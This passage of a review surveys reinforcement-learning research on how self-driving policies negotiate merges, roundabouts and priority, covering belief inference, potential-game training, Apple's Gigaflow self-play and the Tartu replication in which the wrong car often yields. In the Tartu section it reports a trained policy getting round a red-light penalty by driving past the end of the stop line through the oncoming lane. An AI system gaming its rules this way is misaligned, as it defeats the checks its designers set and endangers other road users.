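Bouton and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the return from each possible action, rather than setting thresholds by hand. Its inputs were the beliefs and the positions and speeds of up to four nearby cars. A network trained in dense traffic from the start learned to keep the car on the ramp, which avoided collisions but meant it never merged. They had to begin training in lighter traffic, where attempts to merge succeeded more often.

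They then tested each method in 1,000 simulated merges with 10 to 14 cars on 150 metres of road. A network without beliefs crashed in 2% of the merges. Adding beliefs cut that to about 0.6%, about the same rate as a network given each driver's true cooperation level.

They also tested a planner that searches through simulated futures and has to assume how cooperative other drivers are. It was the fastest method when it assumed that everyone would yield. When it assumed that nobody would, it was the slowest and timed out most often, yet its collision rate was still well above 1%.

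The same planner had no collisions when it knew the true cooperation levels, but it still often ran out of time. Bouton and colleagues think it needed more computing time.

These results overstate how well the belief method works, because it interpreted the drivers with the same formula that the simulator used to move them. On a real road, someone has to estimate probabilities like the 0.7 and 0.2 in the example. If drivers who don't yield brake with probability 0.5 because traffic is stop-and-go, the correct belief after two brakings is 0.66. A car that still uses 0.2 will calculate 0.92 and move in, and will be wrong about one time in three.

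### Estimates that nobody programmed

A network can learn to act on such estimates without anyone giving it Bayes's rule. Suppose it practises a million merges with the drivers in the example. Of the drivers who brake twice, 92% are yielding, so the average reward for moving in after a driver brakes twice reflects that figure. The trained network therefore acts like a car that calculates a 0.92 probability that the driver is yielding, even if it never calculates that number explicitly.

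*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) describes this as turning a hard probabilistic inference problem into a curve-fitting problem. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), a learner that minimises its loss in such a task behaves the same as one that works out the Bayesian answer. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) confirmed this in experiments with recurrent neural networks, which pass a memory from one step to the next.

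The match holds only for networks that have finished learning, and only for the mix of drivers they trained on. If a quarter of drivers on a real road yield, instead of the half in training, the correct belief after a driver brakes twice is 0.80, but the network will still act as if it were 0.92.

A network's inferences also depend on how much of the past its input covers. A single frame with positions and speeds can show that a driver is slow or has left some space, but two frames are needed to show that they have just braked. Tang's policy received two frames, covering 0.2 seconds, and the Parma policy received four images.

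Neither retains what a driver did several seconds ago. Suppose a driver holds their speed when the car first edges in, then brakes half a second later. Both observations together give a belief of 0.57, but a policy based only on the braking acts as if the belief were 0.78. A recurrent network can store the first response and combine it with the second.

In Bouton and colleagues' comparison, the network without beliefs saw only one frame, so it may have done worse because it had no memory. A recurrent network might have closed the gap. Ma, Li and colleagues (2020) tested this more directly in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Latent State Inference and Spatial-Temporal Relationships*. Their car had to turn into traffic at a T-intersection where half of the drivers were conservative and would yield, and the rest were aggressive and would not.

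Drivers gave a faint early clue to their type by how much they closed up on the vehicle ahead when they noticed the merging car. Conservative drivers closed to between 50% and 80% of the original distance, and aggressive drivers to between 40% and 70%. Two-thirds of each group chose a distance between 50% and 70%, where the ranges overlap and the two types can't be told apart.

Ma and colleagues trained a separate recurrent network to recognise the two kinds of driver. The simulator had assigned each driver's type, so it could supply the true types during training. The policy used the true types while it learned and the separate network's estimates when it was tested. This method raised the success rate by 140% with a standard recurrent network, and by 70% with one designed to represent how neighbouring cars influence each other. When the policy and the driver-type estimator shared parts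 of one network, learning one task could interfere with learning the other.

A recurrent network may therefore fail to learn good estimates in a reasonable amount of training, especially from faint clues, even if it could form them in theory. Explicit training needs labels, but nobody knows the true type of a real driver.

Killing, Villaflor and Dolan (2021), in *Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios*, found a use for the hidden information that doesn't require the policy to make an explicit estimate. In their simulation, two cars meet on a residential street where they can pass only if one pulls into a gap between parked cars. While the cars are near each other, each one's reward is proportional to

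(1 − c) × its own speed + c × the other car's speed,

where its cooperativeness c is between 0 and 0.5. A car with a c of 0.5 values both cars' progress equally. The policy knows its own c but not the other car's. The critic, which isn't needed after training, knows both. It can therefore take a stubborn opponent into account when it judges the policy's actions. Gigaflow's policy, too, had to drive among cars whose goals it could not see.

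The policy got both cars through in 99.1% of attempts on average. A rule that predicted which spaces each car could reach succeeded in 96.4%, and a simple distance rule in 89.1%. The rules failed mainly when the two cars were in mirror-image positions and made the same choice. The learned policy could break the tie even when it drove both cars with the same cooperativeness, perhaps because each car responded to small details of the other's movements.

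The policy did equally well against policies from other training runs, but those had learned with the same algorithm and reward, so this is weak evidence of how it would do with people. Also, unlike in a merge, neither car on the street had priority.

### Training all the cars on one score

When several cars learn at once, each one's progress changes the problem for the others, and training may never settle. Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, tried to find rewards that guarantee it will. They model traffic as a Markov game, in which each car has its own reward and the next state depends on what all the cars do. It is a potential game if a single function Φ, the potential, keeps track of every car's gains and losses. Whenever car i alone changes its policy,

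change in J_i = change in Φ,

where J_i is the car's expected return. Cars that each improve their own return then all push the same number upwards. Training by gradient ascent, in which each car repeatedly adjusts its policy in the direction that improves its return, converges to a Nash equilibrium, where no car can gain by changing its policy alone.

According to Yan and Liu, a driving reward qualifies if it has only two kinds of terms. Some depend on the car alone, such as its speed and comfort. The others depend on a pair of cars and must be the same for both, such as a penalty for coming too close. The potential is the sum of these terms, with each pair counted once. If car A gains 2 points by speeding up, but A and car B each lose 5 for being too close, A's return and the potential both change by 2 − 5 = −3.

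This makes priority hard to enforce, because when one car cuts in, the reward can penalise both cars but cannot penalise only the one that broke the rule.

The proof also assumes that when one car changes its policy, the other cars' movements stay the same. But the trained cars observe their neighbours and can react to them. If A's move makes B slow down, B loses some of its reward for speed, and the potential falls by more than A's own return. The guarantee therefore does not seem to cover negotiation, where cars respond to each other.

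The training method can still work without the guarantee. Yan and Liu trained one network to drive nine cars, one on the ramp and eight on the highway, to maximise the potential. This sum includes the speed and comfort of every car, so the cars were in effect working as a team. A highway car could learn to make room because it helped the car on the ramp, which human drivers may be less willing to do.

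For comparison, they trained a single car with the same reward in traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. They tested both policies in 500 simulated merges and averaged the results over five training runs, so some collision counts are fractions.

| Other cars in the test | Training | Collisions per 500 merges | Average speed | Average acceleration or braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained together | Multi-agent | 0 | 11.0 m/s | 0.5 m/s² |
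| Trained together | Single-agent | 0 | 12.0 m/s | 3.0 m/s² |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Multi-agent | 0 | 5.7 m/s | 0.6 m/s² |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Single-agent | 0 | 9.7 m/s | 3.0 m/s² |
| Constant speed | Multi-agent | 15.4 | 1.8 m/s | 0.2 m/s² |
| Constant speed | Single-agent | 15.6 | 2.1 m/s | 0.7 m/s² |

The collision counts were almost identical. Multi-agent training made the ride much smoother, but the car was slower in all three kinds of traffic. Among Intelligent Driver Model cars, the single-agent policy drove 70% faster, but it had an advantage there because it had trained with exactly those cars.

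Neither policy failed to merge in any of these tests, but the traffic was not very dense. During training, for example, the cars started at least 7 metres apart. Denser merges remain difficult. In the heaviest traffic tested in *CARGO* (2026), a study of cooperative driving, the best method merged successfully in 31% of attempts and the next best in 19%. Many of the other attempts ended with neither a collision nor a merge.

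### Tests on recorded highway merges

Yan and Liu also tested both policies on 100 merges recorded on the I-80 highway, replacing the person who had merged with each policy in turn. The multi-agent policy had no collisions, while the single-agent policy averaged 3.6. The multi-agent policy was also slightly faster this time, at 7.1 metres per second compared with 6.8. Learning among other learning cars therefore seems to have helped in traffic that neither policy had trained on.

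The human drivers were faster than both, at 7.9 metres per second, and also had no collisions. But they braked and accelerated harder, and their smallest distance to another vehicle averaged 9.5 metres, compared with 11.5 for the multi-agent policy.

In one recording, the human driver tried to merge ahead of another driver who refused to yield, and had to drop back behind that car. The policy aimed for the gap behind the car throughout. This was a good choice, but in log replay the policy could not get the other driver to make room.

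## Gigaflow: 1.6 billion simulated kilometres of self-play

In the studies described so far, no more than about a dozen cars learned together, usually on a few short stretches of road. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) tried self-play on a far larger scale in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. They built a simulator called Gigaflow, in which one policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of continuous driving, without any human data. Training took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and cost less than $8,000, based on their estimate of under $5 per million kilometres.

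The policy beat earlier systems on three driving benchmarks and learned to merge in heavy traffic. None of the tests included a human driver who could respond to it.

### One network, many kinds of driver

Gigaflow runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once. Each contains up to 150 agents, which start at random places on one of eight town maps and have to reach random goals. The agents range in size from a pedestrian to a truck, but the same neural network controls them all. It has six million parameters, half in the policy and half in a separate critic. Every 0.3 seconds, the policy chooses how sharply to change an agent's acceleration, forwards and sideways.

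The agents drive differently because they have different rewards. Each earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses points for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and uncomfortable driving. The simulator draws most of the reward weights at random for each agent and gives them to the policy as input. For example, the penalty for a collision is a random number between 0 and 3, plus 0.1 for every metre per second of the agent's speed.

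Suppose an agent can enter a roundabout now at 5 metres per second or wait ten seconds for a gap that is certain to be safe. Waiting loses it about 0.06 points, because it reaches the goal later and misses a small reward for moving. A crash loses it the 1 point for reaching the goal and adds a penalty of between 0.5 and 3.5 points. An agent with the lowest penalty therefore does better by entering if the probability of a crash is below about 4%, and an agent with the highest penalty does better if it is below about 1.3%. The same network has to learn to drive with any penalty in this range.

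Some agents run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also made up to 5% of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason. The policy doesn't learn from the erratic agents' own driving, but it has to cope with them.

After training, a developer can choose a driving style by setting the weights. In Parma, a single input controlled how much risk the car took. Gigaflow has 12 inputs, so a developer can, for instance, make the car smoother without making it more cautious. None of them controls how clearly the car shows what it is about to do.

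The reward also has no term for priority at a merge or roundabout. When two agents collide, each one's penalty depends on its own weight and speed, not on which one should have yielded. In a later attempt to reproduce Gigaflow, covered in the next section, the wrong car often yielded.

### Hidden goals and driving styles

During training, each agent observes the position, heading, speed and size of up to 20 nearby agents, but not their acceleration, goals or reward weights. Two cars circulating towards a roundabout entry at 8 metres per second can therefore look identical, even if one will leave at the next exit and the other will drive past the entry. Their crash penalties may also differ, for example 3.8 points for one and 0.8 for the other.

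The policy has to choose an action that does well on average across all the agents that could look like this. Suppose most cars that have slowed to 6 metres per second at a certain distance then let the entering car in. Entering in front of such cars usually succeeds, so training makes the policy more likely to do it. The policy learns to infer intentions from motion without anyone programming the inference, as did the networks in the previous section that learned which drivers yield.

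The inference will sometimes be wrong. Suppose 5% of the cars that slow down are not making room, and entering in front of one of them causes a crash. For an agent that loses 4.5 points in a crash, including the missed goal reward, entering at once has an average penalty of 0.05 × 4.5, or about 0.23 points. Creeping forward for a second first loses it only about 0.006 points. If the extra second reveals which cars are yielding, even the most reckless agent does better by creeping. The inattentive agents are another reason for caution. They drive normally between lapses, so other agents can't identify them by their motion and can protect themselves only by keeping enough room to stop.

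The policy has no memory and sees only a single frame, so it can't tell whether a car has just slowed down or whether a driver refused to make room three seconds ago, except from the cars' current positions.

The other limit is that the agents vary in risk, comfort, size and lane position, but not in conventions. They all share one network. If they have all learned that the car on the left goes first, randomising the reward weights may not change that, in which case the policy never has to deal with a driver who expects the opposite.

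### Learning from rare moments

Most driving is uneventful. On a straight, empty road, a car's return is almost the same as the critic predicted, so the advantage, which is the difference between the two, is close to zero and the policy learns little. Such moments make up more of the data as the policy improves. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discard them before each update, a step they call advantage filtering.

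The algorithm keeps a moving average of the largest absolute advantage in each batch and discards every moment whose absolute advantage is less than 1% of that average. If the average is 2, the cut-off is 0.02, so the algorithm discards a moment when a car on an empty road has an advantage of 0.005. It keeps the moment in the Parma example, where the car had an advantage of 0.14 because a circulating driver slowed down. It would also keep a moment with an advantage of −1.5, where a driver who seemed to be yielding was not.

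Filtering removed about 80% of the data and more than doubled the speed of training, from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps per second. It also produced a better policy, which surprised the researchers. In shorter training runs, the policy trained without filtering missed as many as 5% of its goals because it ran out of time.

### How merging emerged

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues saw the agents perform zipper merges, manage congested roundabouts and resolve occasional gridlock, although nobody had scripted these behaviours. They give no success rates or waiting times for the roundabouts, but they measured merging in two diagnostic tests at different stages of training.

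In the bottleneck test, an accident blocks all but one lane of a highway, and every car has to get past it. The table shows how the cars did as training steps increased, with one step counted for each agent at each moment.

| Training steps | What the cars did at the bottleneck |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Left their lanes and crashed |
| 1 billion | Avoided collisions, but only cars on the right got through |
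| 5 billion | Began to merge, but cars in the leftmost lane usually failed |
| 10 billion | Sometimes merged from the leftmost lane |
| 100 billion | All got through reliably, without incidents |

The cars learned to avoid collisions about a hundred times sooner than they learned to merge reliably. If training had stopped at a billion steps, they would have driven as if following a cautious fixed rule, with few crashes but many cars stuck.

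In the merge test, road closures force three streams of traffic to merge into one without traffic lights. Early in training, only cars turning right succeeded. Cars making U-turns or turning left across traffic succeeded later, and all the cars got through reliably only after the full trillion steps. Copies of the same policy drove every car in both tests, so the results show that the copies can coordinate with each other.

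### Tests with altered inputs

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also changed one thing at a time in a scene and recorded how the networks responded. In one test, the policy had to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. It waited when the car kept its speed and turned when the car yielded. In other tests, it changed lanes to avoid a car cutting in and overtook a car that had stopped unexpectedly.

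The policy therefore adjusts to what another car does, which a fixed-distance rule does only crudely. But the other car followed a script and didn't react to the policy, so these tests can't show whether the policy would creep forward to find out if a driver will yield, or whether doing so would work.

To examine the critic, the researchers placed a car at every point around another vehicle travelling at 36 km/h. The critic's estimate was low for a stationary car just in front of that vehicle, where the car would probably be hit. For faster cars, the low estimates shifted to positions behind the vehicle, where the cars would run into it.

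They also removed the surrounding vehicles one by one. Removing some of them changed the critic's estimate but not the policy's action. For example, a speeding car approaching a queue at a red light makes the scene more dangerous, but a car in the queue may be unable to do anything about it. Both networks also responded to distant events. When the researchers blocked the road 156 metres ahead, the policy took another route.

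### Results among scripted drivers

The researchers tested one trained policy on three benchmarks without further training. CARLA uses routes of 1 to 3 kilometres through artificial towns. Scenarios in nuPlan and Waymax start from situations recorded on real streets and last only 8 to 14 seconds. Scores are out of 100, but each benchmark measures different things.

| Benchmark | How the other cars drive | Gigaflow | Best earlier system |
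|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (average of three sets of routes) | By scripted rules, with lane changes | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | Intelligent Driver Model, along lane centres | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | Intelligent Driver Model, along recorded paths | 99.2 | 94.3 |

The policy achieved these scores without being overly cautious. Its progress score on nuPlan was 93.6, compared with 91.2 for the best earlier system. On Waymax, it drove 7% further in total than the recorded human drivers had in the same situations. The extra distance could come from higher speeds as well as shorter waits, and the benchmark doesn't separate the two.

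The nuPlan and Waymax tests are also too short to show the long waits that fixed rules cause. In the earlier calculation, a car with a ten-second critical gap waited an average of 21.9 seconds at a busy roundabout, and most of these tests would end before a wait that long was over.

The researchers reviewed all 187 collisions that occurred in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. They attributed 104 to the simulated traffic, for instance when a car swerved into the policy's car. In another 78, the vehicles overlapped at the start of the scenario. They judged the remaining five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. On nuPlan, they found none of the 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios to be the policy's fault.

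The five avoidable at-fault collisions occurred across 44,097 Waymax scenarios of eight seconds each. That is about 98 hours of driving, or one such collision every 20 hours. The scenarios are probably harder than average driving, since they include many merges, unprotected turns and encounters with pedestrians. The researchers classified their own policy's collisions, but they published videos of them all.

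Intelligent Driver Model cars don't respond to creeping, so a policy can do very well among them just by finding gaps and avoiding the simulator's odder behaviour.

### Three million kilometres among copies

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also found that the policy drove an average of over 3 million kilometres in Gigaflow, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, before a car collided or left the road. For comparison, they cite an average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States, and 24,800 kilometres per crash in a study of San Francisco.

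For this test, the researchers set every agent to drive cautiously, removed the random errors in how vehicles moved, and had the agents make decisions about 15 times a second instead of three. Each agent also perceived vehicles as slightly larger than they were. All 50 drivers in each world were copies of one policy, and the result shows that these copies almost never misunderstand one another. Human drivers don't share the policy's habits, so the distance between incidents could be much shorter in mixed traffic.

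Some evidence suggests that the policy moves differently from people. The researchers entered it in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which scores how closely simulated traffic matches recorded traffic. It scored 0.62 overall, which was better than several systems trained on human driving but below the 0.72 for the recorded drivers. For speed alone, it scored only 0.26, while those systems scored between 0.33 and 0.43. Drivers use speed as one of the main cues to settle who goes first, so people may find this policy harder to read than its overall score suggests.

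Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out cameras and other sensors. They say that researchers can't make claims about self-play policies on real roads until someone transfers one to a real vehicle.

### Whether learning opponents make the difference

Gigaflow differs from earlier systems in its learning opponents, but also in its scale, randomised rewards and filtering, so its benchmark results can't show how much the learning opponents contributed. Studies that compare training with and without learning opponents have mixed results, as Yan and Liu's study of highway merges did.

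In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning-based Control in a Yield-sign Controlled Intersection*, Gujgiczer and Szabó (2026) trained cars at a simulated crossroads where one road has priority. In the single-agent version, one car learned among ten or more that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. It learned to accelerate through the intersection as fast as possible, a policy the researchers describe as "risky and blind". It often crashed, but sometimes the other cars adjusted their speed in time. In the multi-agent version, four cars learned together, and each received the average of all four rewards.

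The single-agent policy shows the danger of training among cars that brake for anything in front of them. But the reward also encouraged speeding, since a car gained 1 point per decision for driving fast and lost only 5 for a collision. The multi-agent version also had fewer cars, no scripted traffic and a shared reward, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training alongside other cars that are also learning.

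Researchers at the carmaker Xiaomi made a closer comparison in *DriveZero* (2026). Their standard policy trained among vehicles that replayed recordings or followed the Intelligent Driver Model. In the self-play version, the policy also drove up to ten of the surrounding vehicles. The researchers tested both policies on six versions of nuPlan and averaged the scores.

The standard policy scored 93.01 and four self-play versions scored between 92.24 and 93.11, so self-play had no consistent advantage. Their training was not quite equal, because the self-play versions had a quarter as many simulated worlds but twice as many updates. On the version of nuPlan that Gigaflow used, the standard policy scored 94.25, slightly more than Gigaflow's 93.8, but the standard policy had trained on nuPlan recordings and Gigaflow had not.

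The Xiaomi researchers argue that a policy gains little on nuPlan from having learned to interact more naturally, because the benchmark's cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model. This is plausible and applies equally to Gigaflow, so its nuPlan score is weak evidence of how well it negotiates. The researchers also used self-play to train the policy in their small fleet of real vehicles, which they demonstrated on a crowded urban road. But they don't report how that policy compares in real traffic with one trained without self-play.

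Two later systems from Applied Intuition build on Gigaflow. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) adds scripted cars to the self-play traffic, because a policy trained only with copies of itself can learn habits that depend on every car driving alike. Tang kept scripted cars in training for a similar reason. TerraZero scored 94.19 on nuPlan. On InterPlan, a harder benchmark with dense lane changes, accident sites and jaywalking pedestrians, it scored 70.87, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier system.

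On a larger set of InterPlan scenarios, TerraZero's lowest component score was 67.1, for progress along the route, compared with 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions. It had more trouble getting through difficult traffic than staying safe. Wu and colleagues also warn that a policy can score well on nuPlan by driving too cautiously.

The best evidence for training against road users that also learn comes from *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which cars, pedestrians and cyclists learned together. A comparison policy was trained on the same maps with the same vehicle rewards, but only the cars learned, pedestrians followed scripts, and there were no cyclists. On InterPlan's 80 official scenarios, the full version scored 67.50 and the cars-only version 54.19. On the larger set of 335, the gap was smaller, with scores of 70.14 and 66.65.

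Some of that gain may come simply from having met cyclists in training. Cars learned in both versions, so the comparison is about pedestrians and cyclists and doesn't show whether a merging car benefits from practising with other learning cars. Chang and colleagues have not tested SHRED in real traffic, and they caution that right-of-way conventions may not emerge from self-play if the simulator and its rewards leave them out.

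## The Tartu replication: no collisions, but often the wrong car yields

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu in Estonia tested whether priority emerges from self-play. They put two copies of a policy on course to collide and recorded which one gave way. They had trained their policies much as Apple trained Gigaflow, but on a detailed map of Tartu, where they eventually want to drive a real car. The two cars never collided in 63 encounters, but the car on the main road, which had priority, gave way in 59% of them.

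### Self-play on a map of a real city

The map covers 436 km of lanes, with roundabouts, signalled junctions and residential crossroads where the car from the right has priority. Each training episode put 32 vehicles into an area 200 metres square for 20 to 40 seconds. A vehicle earned 0.25 points for each waypoint it reached. It lost up to 1 point in a collision, plus a tenth of that penalty for every metre per second of its speed. The reward weights varied at random between vehicles, as in Gigaflow.

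The map marks the line where a driver facing a stop or yield sign has to stop, but it doesn't show which of the two signs is there. Yield signs are much more common in Tartu, so Sisask and colleagues treated every line as a yield line. A driver may cross a yield line without stopping if nobody is coming, so the researchers set no penalty for crossing one. The policy could observe the lines, but its reward did not depend on them. Both cars also lost points in a collision, whichever had priority.

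### Which car yielded

For the priority test, Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenarios at intersections and roundabouts. In each, one car approached on the main road and the other on a side road with a yield line, and they would collide if both held their speed. The same policy drove both cars, with every penalty set to its maximum, so both were as cautious as the training allowed.

The main-road car yielded in 59% of the scenarios and the side-road car in 41%, which works out at 37 and 26 scenarios. A policy that ignored priority and chose at random which car yields would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. The result is therefore not good evidence that the policy favors the side road, and it looks more like the policy doesn't distinguish between the two roads.

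The researchers then hid the yield lines and reran the scenarios. In 62 of the 63, the same car yielded as before. In the other, the side-road car went first when its yield line was visible and yielded when the line was hidden, which is the reverse of the line's intended effect.

Something other than the line must have determined who went first. The study doesn't identify it, but position and speed are obvious candidates, as in the Delft experiment. A habit such as "the car on the left goes first" would also make the main-road car yield about half the time.

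The lack of collisions in 63 encounters is limited evidence of safety, because a policy that crashed in one of every hundred would still have about an even chance of getting through all 63 without a crash. The researchers judged the outcomes by hand, and for only one of their two models. They didn't report roundabouts separately or say how long the yielding car waited.

### A game with two solutions

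A simple game shows why self-play can avoid crashes without learning priority. Each car either goes or yields. Suppose that a car loses 3 seconds if it yields while the other goes, that both cars lose 8 seconds if both yield, and that a crash is as bad as losing 100 seconds. The first number in each cell is the main-road car's result.

| | Side-road car goes | Side-road car yields |
|---|---|---|
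| **Main-road car goes** | −100, −100 | 0, −3 |
| **Main-road car yields** | −3, 0 | −8, −8 |

As in the driving game described earlier, either car can go first as long as both expect it, but the law requires the side-road car to yield. The two cars lose a total of 3 seconds whichever goes first, so a reward based only on progress and collisions is the same for the legal convention and the illegal one.

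Chance early in training can determine which of them the cars learn. With these numbers, if main-road cars go less than about 8% of the time, a side-road car does better by going than by yielding, and the same holds with the roads swapped. If both kinds of car rarely go at first, the kind that starts going more often first causes the other to learn to yield.

A penalty for taking someone's priority would help only if it were large enough. If the side-road car loses 5 extra seconds for going first, and the main-road car is sure to yield, the side-road car still loses less time by going than by also yielding, which leads to an 8-second standoff. The illegal convention therefore remains stable unless the penalty is above 8 seconds. The penalty also requires a program that recognises the offence, and Sisask and colleagues say they have not yet found a general way to determine whether a vehicle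 yielded at a line. They suggest learning such behaviour from human driving instead.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) describe the general problem in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*. They call two conventions incompatible if play is no longer in equilibrium when one player follows the first and everyone else follows the second. In one of their experiments, ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 training runs, some populations learned to keep left and others to keep right. Agents did well with their training partners but worse among agents from a population with the other convention.

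Signals can be just as arbitrary. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained pairs of agents in which a speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to. There are 6,840 ways to assign different symbols to three landmarks, and agents from separately trained pairs could not communicate. A car's movements have more built-in meaning than a symbol, because a car that creeps forward is closer to entering. But a trained population and the drivers of a real city could still use creeping differently, one to mean "I am about to go" and the other to mean "I am waiting for you to pass."

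A good map settles some conventions. The lanes in Tartu have a direction, and the policy lost points for driving against it, so it never had to choose a side of the road. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) adapted a policy trained on human driving in Boston to Singapore, where people drive on the other side, using self-play on Singapore's map. The share of cars that reached their goal rose from 42% to over 90%. But that measure doesn't show who gave way to whom, and in Tartu the wrong car often yielded even though the map included the yield lines.

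### When the other driver expects priority

A law-abiding driver plays only one of the game's two solutions, the one in which the car on the main road goes first. If the policy behaved as it did in the test, it would clash with such a driver in 59% of similar encounters, whichever road it was on. It would either pull out from the side road in front of a driver with priority or stop on the main road for a driver who was already waiting.

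Suppose a car controlled by the policy is about to enter a roundabout, and a human driver already on it is approaching at 8 metres per second. If the car pulls out when the driver is 24 metres away, and the driver takes one second to react, they have 16 metres left and can stop by braking at 2 metres per second squared, which is fairly gentle. If they are only 16 metres away, they have to brake hard, at 4 metres per second squared. If, at that same distance, they take 1.5 seconds to react because they had priority and weren't expecting anyone to pull out, they have 4 metres left and need to brake at 8 metres per second squared. That is close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road, so there is a near miss or a crash.

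With the roles reversed, the policy's car is circulating and slows down for a human driver at the entry. The human expects it to carry on, so both wait. Both lose a few seconds, and the driver behind the policy's car, who has no reason to expect a stop there, may run into it. The human may also decide to go just as the policy's car starts moving again.

The Tartu test only suggests these outcomes, because no person took part and a policy can change course partway through. Each copy of the policy was responding to the other copy's movements. A person who holds their speed gives the policy a different signal from a copy that slows down, and the policy had trained among cars with very low collision penalties, so it might well back off in time. The test can't show whether it would do so early enough to avoid frightening the other driver.

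### Stop signs, standoffs and careless drivers

The best available evidence on drivers who don't share the policy's habits comes from CARLA, the benchmark with scripted traffic. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations there. In 62%, the policy didn't have to give way to another car. In 24%, it stopped for another car, but before or after the line. In the remaining 14%, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation.

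Driving through a stop sign at an empty junction is illegal, but the researchers had trained the policy to do this by treating every line as a yield line. The 14% is more worrying. Among the violations where another car mattered, the policy failed to yield in more than a third. That share overstates how often it fails, because the sample includes only violations and so leaves out proper stops at the line. Still, two of the Transformer model's 15 collisions with vehicles in CARLA happened because it didn't yield at a four-way stop.

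The policy treated pedestrians much the same way, yielding far more reliably to those about to be in its path than to those who only had the right of way. It stopped in 39% of the 64 scenarios where a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, and gave way in 85% of scenarios where the pedestrian was already walking across, mostly by passing behind them.

Standoffs also occurred on some CARLA routes, when the policy pulled out to pass the vehicle in front and met an oncoming one. Both braked in time, but then neither cleared the road. This is the bottom-right cell of the game, except that the wait is indefinite instead of 8 seconds. The Transformer model has no memory, so it can't distinguish a standoff that has lasted a minute from one that has just begun. Memory alone doesn't seem to solve the problem, however, because the researchers' other model had memory and got blocked more often.

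Sisask and colleagues say the policies probably did poorly in part because they relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Their training records are consistent with this explanation. In 49% of collisions, at least one of the two cars had a collision weight below 0.1, although only about 19% of randomly chosen pairs would include such a car. The other car's collision weight made little difference, so a careful car could do little to protect itself from a careless one. Gigaflow's training traffic included inattentive and erratic drivers to discourage this reliance, but the Tartu study describes no such drivers.

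Even where the reward included a traffic rule, the policy sometimes got round it. The reward penalised crossing the stop line at a red light, but that line spanned only the car's own lane. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected, the car drove round the end of the line through the oncoming lane. A penalty for crossing a yield line while someone is coming might lead to similar workarounds.

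### How much of the gap is scale

Both Tartu models scored far below Gigaflow, but they were much smaller and had much less training. The CARLA figures in the table are averages over three sets of routes.

| | Tartu, Deep Sets | Tartu, Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 596,000 | 638,000 | 6 million |
| Simulated driving | 630 years | 57 years | 9,500 years |
| Graphics processors | 1 | 1 | 8 |
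| CARLA score | 25 | 23 | 94.7 |
| Waymax score | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |
| Waymax collision rate | 4.3% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

Each Tartu model took eight to ten days to train on one recent processor, or at most 240 hours of processor time. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used 1,900 hours, though on older processors, and they trained on CARLA's own maps.

The CARLA scores make the Transformer look worse at avoiding other cars than it was. CARLA multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions, and many of the Transformer's infractions were at red lights. About 84% of the red-light infractions inspected occurred when the light changed after the car had crossed the line, which CARLA penalises and the Tartu simulator didn't. The Transformer's collision rates with vehicles and pedestrians were broadly similar to Gigaflow's.

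Sisask and colleagues propose longer training and larger models as one way to close the gap, although model size made little difference in their early experiments. More training would probably reduce the collisions and blocked turns, because the policy loses points for both. There is no such reason to expect it to correct the priority error, because the policy loses no points when the wrong car yields and nobody crashes.

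Nobody has published the same priority test for Gigaflow. Gigaflow had almost no stop-sign violations in CARLA, which may mean that its reward covered stop signs. The main text of the Gigaflow paper mentions a penalty for running stop signs, but the detailed reward formula includes only red lights. Sisask and colleagues could not tell which was right.

### Where road rules did emerge

An earlier study had more encouraging results. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) rewarded simulated cars for reaching their destinations quickly without colliding. The cars began to keep to lanes, obey traffic lights and leave a safe distance. They detected their surroundings with simulated laser beams, some of which the researchers made fail at random.

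Poor perception and dense traffic mattered most. A car alone at an intersection did not need the lights. Cars obeyed the lights more often as traffic grew and more of the beams failed, because they could no longer see well enough to get through on red. Lanes became clearer when 25% or 50% of the beams failed, but at 75% the cars learned poorly.

The Tartu cars drove among many other vehicles and perceived them perfectly. A car that knows exactly where another car is and how fast it is moving can avoid a crash without a yield line, which may be why hiding the lines changed so little. The researchers could test this explanation by adding sensor errors, a step they already consider necessary before real driving.

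Sensor errors might lead the policy to use the yield line, but incorrectly. In Pal and colleagues' study, the traffic lights were just three numbers, and the researchers found out only after training which one each population treated as red. On a one-way highway, the faster cars settled in the right-hand lane, where drivers in most of Europe would expect the slower ones. A population with poor sensors could similarly learn that the car behind the yield line goes first.

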